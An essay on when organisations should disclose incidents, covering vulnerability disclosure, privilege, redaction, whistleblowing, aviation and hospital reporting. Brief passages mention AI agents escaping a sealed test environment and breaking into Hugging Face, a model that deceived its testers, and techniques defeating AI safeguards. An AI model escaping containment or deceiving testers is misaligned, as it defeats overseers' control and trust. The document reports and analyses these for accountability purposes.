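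Whether to identify an accused person ought to depend partly on their seniority. Other hospitals can learn everything they need from a dosing error without knowing which nurse made it. But if a chief executive overrode the safety check, her position is part of what happened, and an account that mentions only "a member of staff" would mislead readers. A finding against someone with that much power should normally name the office, which in practice identifies the person.

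### Flaws that attackers could use

*Coordinated disclosure* means first telling the party that can fix a vulnerability, then telling the public after a fix or a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

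In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists without describing it. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team names the maker and the product, and gives the date of its report and the date the deadline expires. Companies that build the affected software into their own products then know that a fix is coming. The announcement helps attackers little if the product is a large operating system, but it could narrow their search considerably if the product is a small file-transfer program. The approach is a reasonable default that may need exceptions for small products.

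OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, and it leaves more to judgement. A security engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI sends it privately to the software's maker, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maker's explicit consent. The policy sets no strict timetable. OpenAI may publish without consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if the maker can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect people or the public interest. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy.

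This flexibility has some merit, because volunteers maintain much open-source software and a team using AI to find flaws could send them more reports than they can handle in 90 days. But when a flaw has stayed private for six months, outsiders can't tell whether the two sides are still negotiating or someone forgot an e-mail. With a deadline, the maker has to ask for more time, and someone has to decide whether to give it. OpenAI could keep most of the flexibility by setting a default date and recording a reason for each extension.

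The danger of copycat attacks also stops being a reason for silence once the flaw is fixed or the system is shut down. Services Australia took its statistics portal offline on 15 September 2026, and after that nobody could use the flaw there. Unless other systems had the same weakness, this danger could not justify waiting nine more days before the prime minister told the public.

Some knowledge, such as a technique that defeats most AI safeguards, stays dangerous for much longer, so the organisation has to review the decision to withhold it regularly instead of setting an end date. It should still preserve all the evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish what an organisation needs to log to reconstruct an incident from what it should disclose. They also warn that someone might attack a company that must report attacks, hoping the report will expose confidential material. A fixed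 limit on what goes into public reports would make such attacks less rewarding.

The help that a public account would give attackers is easy to overstate. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions still open in July 2026 about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents: how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how quickly it alerted the parties affected, and when it meant to resume testing. No one could learn how to break in from the answers. A long detection time might encourage an attacker slightly, but every potential victim would want to know about it. Another of the paper's questions, about the design of the sealed test environment from which the agents escaped, is more sensitive. OpenAI could withhold the design and still say whether the environment had met the company's own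 standards.

### Unfinished investigations

Early disclosure can spoil an investigation. Witnesses who read each other's statements may start to remember the same things, and a guilty employee who learns what evidence investigators are looking for may delete it. The first explanation is often wrong, so disclosing it may lead newspapers to blame an innocent technician. Another reason for privacy is that it reduces the pressure to conform in Prat's model.

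These are reasons to hold back statements, theories and names for a time. Arnold and Llerena propose that when rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report once the organisation has resolved the incident. An organisation can adopt the same two steps itself. The notice should give the date of the event, the harm known so far, what affected people can do to protect themselves, and the date of the next report. If the investigators need longer, they can announce a new date and explain why.

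A claim that discussion must stay secret to be honest deserves some suspicion. The Supreme Court accepted this premise for American presidents and their advisers, but a law review article described by the Federation of American Scientists disputes it. Although accident investigators differ from presidential advisers, they too can publish their reasoning once they finish.

### Confidences and legal privilege

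Organisations often hold information that belongs to someone else. A customer may describe a weakness in its own network, or a partner may ask for silence about a joint test. The simplest remedy is to ask permission separately for disclosing the name, the technical details and the fact that something happened. A third party can decide whether its own information stays confidential, but it has no right to demand silence on behalf of others. Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The agency could reasonably ask for that with details of its own defences, but if the stolen files had described identifiable patients, those patients would have had their own claim to be told.

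Legal privilege lets people speak frankly to a lawyer. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that it covers what a company's employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An engineer can decline to reveal what she wrote to the lawyer about a valve, but she can't use privilege to avoid saying whether she closed it. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary accident report therefore shouldn't make the facts of the accident privileged, though companies are sometimes tempted to do it for that reason.

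American hospitals also have a special privilege. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which collects such reports and advises on prevention. Courts generally can't order the hospital to produce that analysis. Congress wanted doctors to describe their mistakes to people who could learn from them.

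Critics object that the privilege can hide negligence. A hospital may conclude in a protected document that it gave a nurse too many patients, and the family of the patient who died may never see that conclusion. Defenders reply that the family's lawyer can still demand the facts in a lawsuit. The Act doesn't protect medical charts or other original records and has an exception for evidence of a crime, and the lawyer can question witnesses. Courts have also resisted attempts to extend the privilege. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law already required it to keep.

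The reply is valid but incomplete, because a family that doesn't suspect something went wrong won't sue or ask to see the chart. The privilege is therefore defensible when the hospital also tells the patient or the family about the error, and much less so when it doesn't. An organisation that borrows the idea for its own internal reviews should accept the same condition. It can protect the analysis, provided that the people affected learn of the event and can see the original records.

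### Trade secrets and reputation

A company has a fair claim to keep secret a method that competitors would copy. But in an AI company, that method may also be the source of a safety problem. For example, details of how a developer trained a model might be very valuable to a rival and might also explain why the model deceived its testers.

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, limits what developers may redact from the safety documents they must publish. A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, so avoiding embarrassment is not a valid reason. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. This makes the secret a shallow one, because readers can see that something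 is missing and why. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

A developer could still apply the label "trade secret" too broadly. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a stricter arrangement. A company would publish its redaction policy in advance, redact only very dangerous information and intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and flag any redaction that hides something readers need to judge the risk. Named outsiders without financial ties to the company would read the redacted passages and comment publicly on whether each cut was reasonable. This outside review is the important addition, because readers can't check for themselves whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret. Redwood Research admits that the full scheme would be expensive, and suggests that companies pilot it first while keeping control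 over what the reviewers may release.

Too little protection for intellectual property can also lead to under-reporting, because people fear exposing it. Pustozerova and colleagues make this point, citing the difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The risk of under-reporting is a good reason to show sensitive material only to a few trusted reviewers, but it doesn't justify withholding it from everyone.

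Protecting the organisation's reputation does not pass the test on its own. When a true and relevant fact damages a reputation, it does so by correcting what people believed, and they had reason to want that correction. This reason for secrecy also gets stronger as incidents get worse, and it never expires. An organisation couldn't announce a rule of withholding details to protect its reputation without defeating the rule, because everyone would then treat its silence as evidence of an embarrassing incident. Their suspicion would have a morally good basis, as Luban requires.

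Organisations usually defend withholding details by saying the public will misunderstand them. Sometimes the public does, and frank organisations suffer for it. Arnold and Llerena expect that, as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. But an organisation can address a likely misunderstanding by adding context, or by waiting a day or two to check a figure. An individual's reputation before a finding is a separate concern, because the accusation may be false, and the protection for accused people already covers it.

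### Signs that a reason is a pretext

Each legitimate reason for withholding details has limits, which suggest what abusing that reason would look like. Kirkus Reviews quotes Bok's remark that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse", so restrictions originally imposed for honest reasons are worth checking as well as new ones.

- The organisation conceals the existence of the incident when its stated reason covers only some details. Privacy can explain a missing name, but it rarely explains a missing event.
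- There is no end date or review date. This is often mere laziness, and the best way to find out is to ask for a date and see what happens.
- The person who decides on secrecy is the subject of the complaint, or answers for the failure. In a very small organisation this may be hard to avoid at first, but that person can still hand the decision to someone else.
- The secrecy is wider than its reason. A board that closes a whole report because two pages contain medical records is an example. Costas and Grey observe that some organisations with ingrained cultures of secrecy keep more secret than they need to, and come to value information because it is secret, so excess doesn't always mean guilt.
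- The affected party hasn't heard. An organisation may need an hour or a day to find out whom it has harmed. After that there are few innocent explanations, because the affected party is usually the one that most needs to act.
- Staff may not discuss the matter, even with the board, a regulator or a lawyer. Investigators can fairly ask witnesses not to compare their evidence for a few weeks. A permanent ban on mentioning that anything happened protects no evidence.

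Some signs are more informative than others. Busy, honest organisations often forget end dates and withhold too many pages, but they have less reason to leave a victim uninformed or forbid an employee to speak to the board. The response to a simple question is also informative. An honest official who has withheld too much can easily release the excess, while someone using a pretext will tend to give a new reason when the old one expires.

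People who want to avoid leaving evidence may also stop writing things down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that civil servants might respond to freedom-of-information laws by discussing matters in conversation instead of on paper. An organisation that makes its records visible should therefore say which decisions its staff must record, such as a decision to override a safety test.

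### A complaint against a founder

Suppose a charity with 24 staff tests medical devices for hospitals. Its founder runs it and sits on its five-member board. An engineer tells the board's chair that, after a meeting on 3 March, the founder told her to leave a failed battery test out of a report to a hospital. She says he then hinted that he might not renew her contract. She wants to stay anonymous.

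Her request is a good reason to withhold her name, but not to withhold the battery result from the hospital or the complaint from the board. If the founder hears of her request and argues that "confidentiality" requires everyone to say nothing, he is using her protection for his own benefit.

Removing the engineer's name may not hide her identity, because details that seem harmless alone can identify her together. The charity has 23 employees besides the founder. If the chair says the person is an engineer, there might be nine candidates left. Adding that the person attended the meeting on 3 March might leave three, and adding that their contract is due for renewal might leave one. The founder remembers whom he spoke to, so an accurate account of the conversation will identify the engineer to him, whatever the chair removes.

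The chair should explain this before going further, and shouldn't promise anonymity she can't provide. She can promise to tell as few people as possible, to warn the engineer before revealing anything that could identify her, and to treat retaliation as a separate offence. She should also say that she can't stay silent about the battery if patients may be in danger.

The investigation can begin with evidence that doesn't depend on the engineer. An outside specialist could copy the test logs and compare them with every battery report from the past year, so that the review doesn't single out one meeting. If the logs show a failed test that a report omits, the board can ask the founder to explain the omission without mentioning a complainant.

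The alleged threat is harder to handle, because perhaps only two people heard it. The founder can't answer the accusation properly unless he knows what he is supposed to have said and to whom. If the engineer won't agree to let him be told, the board can't fairly punish him for the threat on her word alone. It can still take all contract renewals out of his hands for six months, which protects her without singling her out.

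The various audiences can then have different accounts.

- The hospital hears at once that the battery failed a test and that the earlier report omitted it. It needs no names.
- The three board members other than the chair and the founder hear the full allegation except for the engineer's name, which only the chair and the outside investigator know. The founder takes no part in their discussion.
- The staff hear that the board is investigating a complaint about a senior leader, who is conducting the inquiry, how to contact that person, and when to expect a result. They remain free to discuss their own experiences.
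- The public may not need to hear about the accusation while it is unproven, unless patients outside that hospital are at risk. If the board upholds the complaint, it should publish what the founder did, what the board did about it, and which reports the charity has corrected, because hospitals and donors rely on his word.

If the evidence is inconclusive, the board should tell everyone who heard about the inquiry that it could not establish what happened. This is different from finding the complaint false, and both the founder and the engineer are entitled to have the outcome reported accurately. The charity can also give the number of complaints about leaders in its annual report, but because it is so small, it should leave out the month and the department.

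Timing can also identify someone. If colleagues saw the engineer leave the chair's office in tears on Monday, they would know from a notice to staff on Tuesday who had complained. The chair could wait for the board's next monthly notice to staff, as long as the hospital and the other board members don't have to wait until then too.

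## Experiments on disclosure, being watched and speaking up

In the charity example, an engineer reported an improper order and a board acted on her report, but real people may do neither. Researchers have run experiments on how audiences interpret silence, how people work when their superiors can watch them, and whether people who receive an unethical request tell anyone.

### How audiences interpret silence

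The unravelling argument predicts that outsiders will assume the worst about whatever an organisation leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender chooses whether to disclose private information, and a receiver must then act on what was or wasn't disclosed.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. This would have done little harm if receivers had drawn the right conclusion from silence, but many were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions also fitted their stated beliefs, so their mistake was probably in what they believed about silence rather than in careless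 play.

The five organisations rated 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 can show how trusting readers affect disclosure. Suppose 60% of readers are trusting and give any silent organisation the overall average of 50, while the other 40% correctly work out the average of the silent ones. The organisation rated 25 now stays silent alongside the one rated 0, so unravelling is incomplete. Their true average is 12.5, but readers' average rating of them is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 35, which is better than the 25 that the higher-rated one would get by publishing. If only 20% of readers are trusting, staying silent would earn it 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 20, so it publishes and unravelling is complete.

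Experimenters can easily give participants feedback, but people outside the laboratory rarely get it. A patient who trusts a hospital that discloses nothing may never learn that her trust was misplaced. An organisation could provide some feedback by publishing a yearly list of incidents that it initially withheld and has since disclosed, so that readers learn what its silence usually means.

People may also be less suspicious in ordinary life than they were in the game, because the game's receivers knew that the sender had something to disclose. But a real audience includes journalists and rivals, who have other ways of finding out what the sender withholds.

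### Work groups behind a curtain

If audiences trust silence too much, an organisation might try to let everyone see everything. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes a mobile-phone plant in southern China where managers had almost done that. Nothing blocked the view across factory floors as long as several football fields, and the 14,000 staff wore hats coloured by rank and job.

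Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines for a month as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Experienced workers taught the students both a quick way of doing a job and the official way. They told the students to use the official way whenever a manager or customer came into sight. One student thought the workers' method of applying bar-code stickers was at least four times faster than the official one. Lines slowed down when managers watched them.

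The workers earned a flat rate for each shift, so working faster brought them no extra money. They hid their better methods because explaining them took effort and using them openly could get them into trouble. A training coordinator with nine years at the plant said that when workers suggested an improvement, people asked how much it was worth, and the workers didn't have the data to answer. Junior supervisors helped workers hide their methods by warning them when someone was coming, and the coloured hats made managers easy to spot from a distance. The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty even though workers knew of improvements, and an unused reporting channel is likewise poor evidence that nobody in an organisation has concerns.

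Bernstein returned ten months later, intending to make the lines even more visible. Then a worker remarked that her line would be much more productive with curtains all around it, and he tested her idea instead. The plant had 16 lines, each with a day crew and a night crew, making nearly identical USB data cards. He picked two lines at random and kept them behind curtains for five months. The table gives the average number of defect-free units that each line made per hour.

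| | Before the curtains | After the curtains | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crews behind curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| 28 crews in the open | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The crews behind curtains therefore gained 24.9 units an hour relative to the others, or about 12%. Bernstein describes the gain as "as large as 10–15 percent", but his estimates fell to between 14.5 and 17 units an hour, or 7 to 8%, when he allowed for lasting differences between individual lines.

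According to the workers, about a third of the gain came from adjusting the line when something went wrong, a third from trying out new ideas, and a third from having fewer interruptions and no need to hide. The students counted 16 new ideas being tried in the first week. On one line, workers copied down English error messages they couldn't read, and their supervisor got an engineering manager to translate them. After that, the workers could fix simple faults themselves instead of stopping to wait for an engineer.

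Managers could still see how much each line produced, because a computer system recorded defect-free output in real time. After about a month, analysts noticed the improvement, and people went inside the curtains to find out what had changed. The curtains had hidden the workers' methods for a while but not their results, which resembles Prat's distinction between seeing decisions and seeing their consequences. However, these workers were mainly trying to avoid complaints and had less reason to worry about looking unskilled.

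The curtains didn't stop the workers from misreporting their output to outsiders. In the first part of the study, a student had noticed that the person filling in a line's public whiteboard wrote down 240 units every hour without looking at the computer's count. Once the curtains were up, the workers moved the whiteboards outside and kept writing figures that always met the target, while screens inside showed the true numbers. The company knew its real output only because it had a second record that the workers didn't write. An organisation that gives a team privacy needs such a record, for example automatic logs that the team can't edit.

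The experiment also measured output, not safety. Some of the hidden shortcuts involved protective gloves, which workers wore on one hand only or cut open at the fingertips. One worker said not every task needed gloves and managers required them for show. That may have been true, but someone who skips a necessary precaution is likely to say the same thing. Bernstein's measure excluded defective units, so the extra output didn't simply come from sloppy work. But a shortcut that causes a serious accident once in ten years would probably look harmless in five months of data.

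Bernstein acknowledges that he studied a single company and couldn't test whether its culture mattered. He also couldn't take the curtains down to see whether the gain disappeared, because the factory was entering its busiest season. The workers might have sped up just because they felt special. His main answer is that the night crews thought the curtains were for something the day crews were doing, but the crews swapped shifts about once a month, so that belief may not have lasted. The students' detailed accounts of what workers did behind the curtains are better evidence that privacy itself made the difference.

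### A committee that discovered its own transcripts

The factory workers were hiding from their managers. People may also behave differently when the audience is the public and won't see anything for years. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) studies such a case in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. It uses a natural experiment, meaning an event that changed people's circumstances without any action by the researchers.

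Staff taped the committee's meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that staff had been typing up the tapes and keeping the transcripts since the 1970s. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to transcripts of new meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they expected publication.

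The committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He argued that members needed to test half-formed ideas on each other and wouldn't do so if the public could read them. Supporters of publication expected members to prepare better if they knew outsiders would judge them.

Hansen and colleagues analysed 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006, all under Greenspan, and used software to sort what members said into topics. Once members knew that their discussions would be published, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. The economy also changed over those years, which could explain some of the difference, so the researchers compared new members with experienced ones at the same meetings. New members are still building their reputations, so the prospect of publication should affect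 them more.

Newcomers reacted differently in the two main parts of a meeting. In the first part, members describe the state of the economy, having spent weeks gathering information. Newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics in this part than before, relative to experienced members, which suggests that they were preparing more. In the second part, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond, largely without a script. Newcomers spoke up less often in this part, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which suggests that they were conforming.

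Hansen and colleagues compare the two effects by measuring how much each member influenced the topics that colleagues later discussed. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers take this as a sign that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

This is useful evidence that openness has some benefits, but influencing what a committee discusses is different from making good decisions. A newcomer with good statistics may change the topics discussed while keeping her doubts about the chairman's proposal to herself. That trade-off could be acceptable on a committee of 19 economists and bankers who have read the same forecasts, but it would be worse in a safety review, where the person who keeps quiet may be the only one who has seen the fault.

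Another possible explanation is that members moved their arguments out of the recorded meeting. Greenspan did visit the governors individually beforehand to explain his views. But the results were stronger for the regional bank presidents alone, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances for such conversations.

Even a five-year delay didn't remove the pressure to conform. An organisation that promises to publish word-for-word records of its incident reviews should expect some loss of frankness, however long it delays publication. It could instead publish the decision, the reasons and every substantial objection without saying who raised it. It could also ask members to write down their views before the most senior person speaks, since newcomers on the Fed's committee conformed in the part of the meeting where they responded to the chairman.

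The factory and committee studies both suggest that people need some privacy for work in progress, though the committee study also shows that people prepare better when they expect an audience. In both cases outsiders could still follow the results, through the computer's output figures at the factory and the committee's published minutes. In the laboratory game the sender could withhold the result itself, and many receivers were misled. These findings support the two-step approach to unfinished investigations, with a prompt notice first and a full report later. But none of the studies involved an accident, so applying them to incidents requires some inference.

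### Obeying, refusing and reporting

Giving a team privacy is safe only if someone inside it will speak up when the team does something wrong. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) reports an experiment in which 149 people received an unethical request from an experimenter, which involved writing a message connected with a supposed study of sensory deprivation. Of the participants, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported him to a higher authority.

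A separate group of 138 people predicted what they would do in the same situation, and only 4% thought they would obey. The people who write reporting policies probably have similar confidence in themselves and their colleagues. A leader who says "my staff would tell me" is making the same kind of prediction, and shouldn't rely on it without checking how often staff have told him unwelcome things.

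When someone refuses but doesn't report, the experimenter can ask the next person, and nobody with authority over the experimenter learns what he is doing. About 21 people in this experiment refused and about 14 reported, so most of those who objected did not alert anyone. In an organisation, a manager might notice that an engineer has declined to sign a test report and quietly find another engineer to sign it. Recording refusals to sign, and sending the record to someone other than the manager, would let some of these objections serve as warnings.

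The experiment found no significant differences in personality between people who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported. But a comparison with about 14 reporters can detect only large differences, so character may matter more than the result suggests. The result doesn't establish that circumstances matter more than character, or that hiring braver people won't help.

The share of people who obey also varies widely with the request. In an earlier exploratory study, *Defying Unjust Authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) ordered participants to make up to 15 increasingly hostile comments to another person as he failed at a task. Only 30% carried out the orders, and most refused as the insults got worse. This may be because each insult had an obvious victim, whereas a written message did not. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but if true, it would be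 a problem for safety reporting, because an engineer who leaves a failed battery test out of a report will probably never meet the patient who depends on the battery.

### When a career is at stake

Participants who report an experimenter risk very little, because the experimenter doesn't control their salaries and they can leave when the session ends. Employees who report their chief executive may face harassment, dismissal or pressure to resign, and their colleagues may stop trusting them. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of how researchers study whistleblowing, cites a well-established definition of it as disclosure by members of an organisation. Laboratory volunteers are members only in a very loose sense.

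The share of volunteers who reported the experimenter, 9%, is therefore a poor estimate of how many employees would report a leader. Fear of losing their jobs should make the true figure lower. But employees have weeks to think, can ask a friend or lawyer for advice, and may care much more about their patients than a volunteer cares about a stranger's research project, all of which should make it higher. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger.

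A short experiment also leaves out what people learn from each other. Employees often know what happened to the last person who complained, and that may affect them more than the written policy. A leader can punish a complainant over many months, for instance by giving her dull work or leaving her out of meetings, and each step may look innocent on its own. Researchers could hardly threaten the careers of randomly chosen employees to study this, so the evidence must come mainly from real cases.

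Anonymity is also hard to study among strangers. Bernstein could promise it to the factory workers because the site employed 65,000 people. Once he removed identifying details, managers could not work out who had said what, but the chair of a charity with nine engineers can't make the same promise.

Of the experiments described here, the factory study comes closest to real working life because its workers had jobs to lose, but they had little to fear. The students saw a few workers receive warnings and nothing more serious, and at least one worker praised the plant for its fairness. The workers still hid improvements that their employer would have welcomed. An engineer with damaging news about the person who renews her contract has far stronger reasons to keep quiet.

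## Records from aviation, hospitals, mines and company filings

Field records cover people with more to lose than laboratory volunteers, such as pilots who could lose their licences and surgeons whose patients could sue them. But a record exists only if somebody chose to make it, so a change in the number of reports may reflect a change in safety, in how honestly people report, or both.

### Why a safer unit can report more errors

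Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies how teams learn, compared drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. She expected the well-led units to make fewer errors, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reported that units with better-rated nurse managers had more recorded errors. An assistant who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed staff. Nurses tended to talk openly about mistakes in the units with high counts and to expect blame in those with low counts. Edmondson concluded that the well-led units were probably catching and reporting more of their errors, not making more. Eight units are too few to confirm her explanation, but it is plausible enough to cast doubt on any ranking of units by reported errors.

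Suppose one hospital unit makes 40 errors a month and its nurses report 60% of them, while another makes 80 and its nurses report 10%. The hospital's records show 24 errors in the first unit and 8 in the second, so the safer unit looks three times as dangerous. If the hospital reprimands the first unit's manager and her nurses start reporting only 10%, the recorded count falls to 4 and the unit appears to have improved, even though it still makes 40 errors a month.

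Comparing incident reports with a measure that staff don't control helps to show whether a rise in reports reflects more honesty or more danger. Nurses can leave a wrong dose out of the log, but they can't easily hide a death, a lawsuit or an inspector's finding. If reports rise while deaths and lawsuits stay level or fall, people are probably being more honest. If all three rise, the unit has probably become more dangerous. Setting managers a target of fewer incident reports encourages silence, and staff will probably report less.

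### How confidential reporting works in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to pass on such warnings.

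1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA a form describing what happened. The reporter's name goes on a separate strip.
2. At least two analysts read the report. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back to the reporter and removes identifying details from the report.
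5. NASA puts many of the reports in a database that anyone can search, and publishes some of the lessons in a newsletter.

The returned strip can help a pilot avoid a penalty. If the FAA learns of the event another way, such as from radar, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule. But under its Advisory Circular 00-46, it won't fine him or suspend his licence if he can prove he sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found him in violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that raise doubts about a pilot's competence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the name attached.

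These limits keep the system close to just culture. Reporting to NASA protects a pilot who strays from his assigned altitude through inattention, but not one who does so on purpose. It also does not protect anyone from responsibility for a crash.

NASA has received around 100,000 reports a year in recent years, and about two million since the reporting programme began. These figures are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. A pilot has a stronger reason to report a mistake if he thinks a controller noticed it, because he may soon need the waiver. The database therefore probably over-represents errors that other people were likely to notice.

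Keeping the regulator out of the system makes reporters less afraid, and it also helps because, as Wei and Heim note, a regulator may not want to collect incident reports if a large number would make it look bad. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so it has less reason to worry about this. Wei and Heim also describe how the National Transportation Safety Board lets outside parties take part in its investigations. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, because they get access to what the investigators learn.

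The number of crashes the reports have prevented is hard to estimate. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning instruments have all improved, and there is no otherwise identical aviation industry without confidential reporting to compare against.

Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake used to risk punishment, and journalists could obtain their reports. In 2001 parliament passed a law that made reporting compulsory and confidential. Controllers who report promptly can't be punished for what they report, unless there was an accident or they were grossly negligent, but they can be punished for failing to report. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, says that the Danish air traffic control service received 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year. Flying in Denmark can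 hardly have become 65 times more dangerous in a year, so almost all of the extra reports must describe events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves.

The Danish law introduced confidentiality, protection against punishment and a duty to report at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase. The duty alone would probably have had little effect, because a manager can't easily punish someone for hiding a near miss that nobody else saw.

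European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, extended a similar bargain to all member states. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed types of event within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the event reveals a safety risk, the employer must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally finish within three months. Giving prompt notice and reporting findings later also suits unfinished investigations in general.

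The regulation bars employers from punishing staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or a serious and obvious disregard of risk. It also requires each employer to write down its just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Each country must name a body outside the company to which employees can complain if their employer breaks these protections, and may not penalise them for complaining. The public gets much less information, mainly summaries and statistics without names.

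### Telling patients about errors

Aviation reports help other professionals, but a passenger on a flight that nearly crashed may never find out. Hospitals have tried telling harmed patients what happened, though many have been reluctant, partly because admitting fault might lead to a lawsuit.

The University of Michigan's hospitals used to send each claim for compensation to a defence lawyer. In July 2001 they began investigating claims themselves. If they found an error, they admitted fault and offered compensation. If they found none, they explained why and contested the claim. By February 2003 they were also looking for injuries that patients had not complained about. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared the two periods in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*.

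| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average liability cost per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

Honesty there did not bring the large increase in lawsuits that people had feared. The average cost of each lawsuit also fell, from about $406,000 to $228,000.

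Meanwhile, reports by staff and others to the hospitals' risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. These included injuries, potential injuries and any other concern. The rise is much more likely to mean that people became more willing to report than that the hospitals became almost six times as dangerous, since patients were suing about a third as often. The disclosure programme doesn't deserve all the credit, because reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000. But linking reports to a system that told patients about errors didn't scare staff into silence.

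One reason may be that the hospitals usually settled in their own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national data bank of malpractice payments. This resembles the protection that aviation gives people who report incidents, except that the patient still hears what happened. It might also make a doctor's bad record harder for other employers to spot, although the hospitals kept a claims history for each doctor and reported it where required.

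The number of patients who received compensation also fell, from about 53 a year to 32. Kachalia and colleagues suggest several explanations, including fewer injuries, patients satisfied with an apology, and a refusal to pay off weak claims. They also acknowledge that the hospitals may not have disclosed every error. Patients who trust a hospital to be honest may believe it when it denies a mistake. Nobody can tell from liability figures whether that trust was justified, because patients who never learn of an error don't make claims. A hospital could find out by asking an outsider to pick medical charts at random and check whether each patient harmed by an error was told about it.

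#### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

The Michigan study had no comparison group. In 1994 the state had made it harder to sue doctors by capping some damages and requiring six months' notice before a lawsuit, and claims were declining across Michigan in the later part of the study. If claims at similar hospitals without a disclosure programme had fallen by 25% over the same period, Michigan's rate would have fallen from 7.03 to 5.27 without the programme. The programme could then account for only the further fall to 4.52, a reduction of 14% instead of 36%.

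The hospitals' own actuaries had predicted a stable rate of claims, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower. That is some evidence that the programme helped, but the forecast could have been wrong. The hospitals also employed their own doctors and ran their own insurance company, so they could admit fault without first persuading an outside insurer, and other hospitals may find that harder.

Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, and her colleagues followed similar programmes in Massachusetts. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) reports that 91% of the events handled by the programmes didn't meet the criteria for compensation and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. According to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology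 does not lead to increase in lawsuits*, the hospitals reviewed 989 events between 2013 and 2015, and the median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 for patients across the country who won malpractice lawsuits in 2015. This comparison makes the programmes look better than it should, because patients who win in court probably have worse injuries on average.

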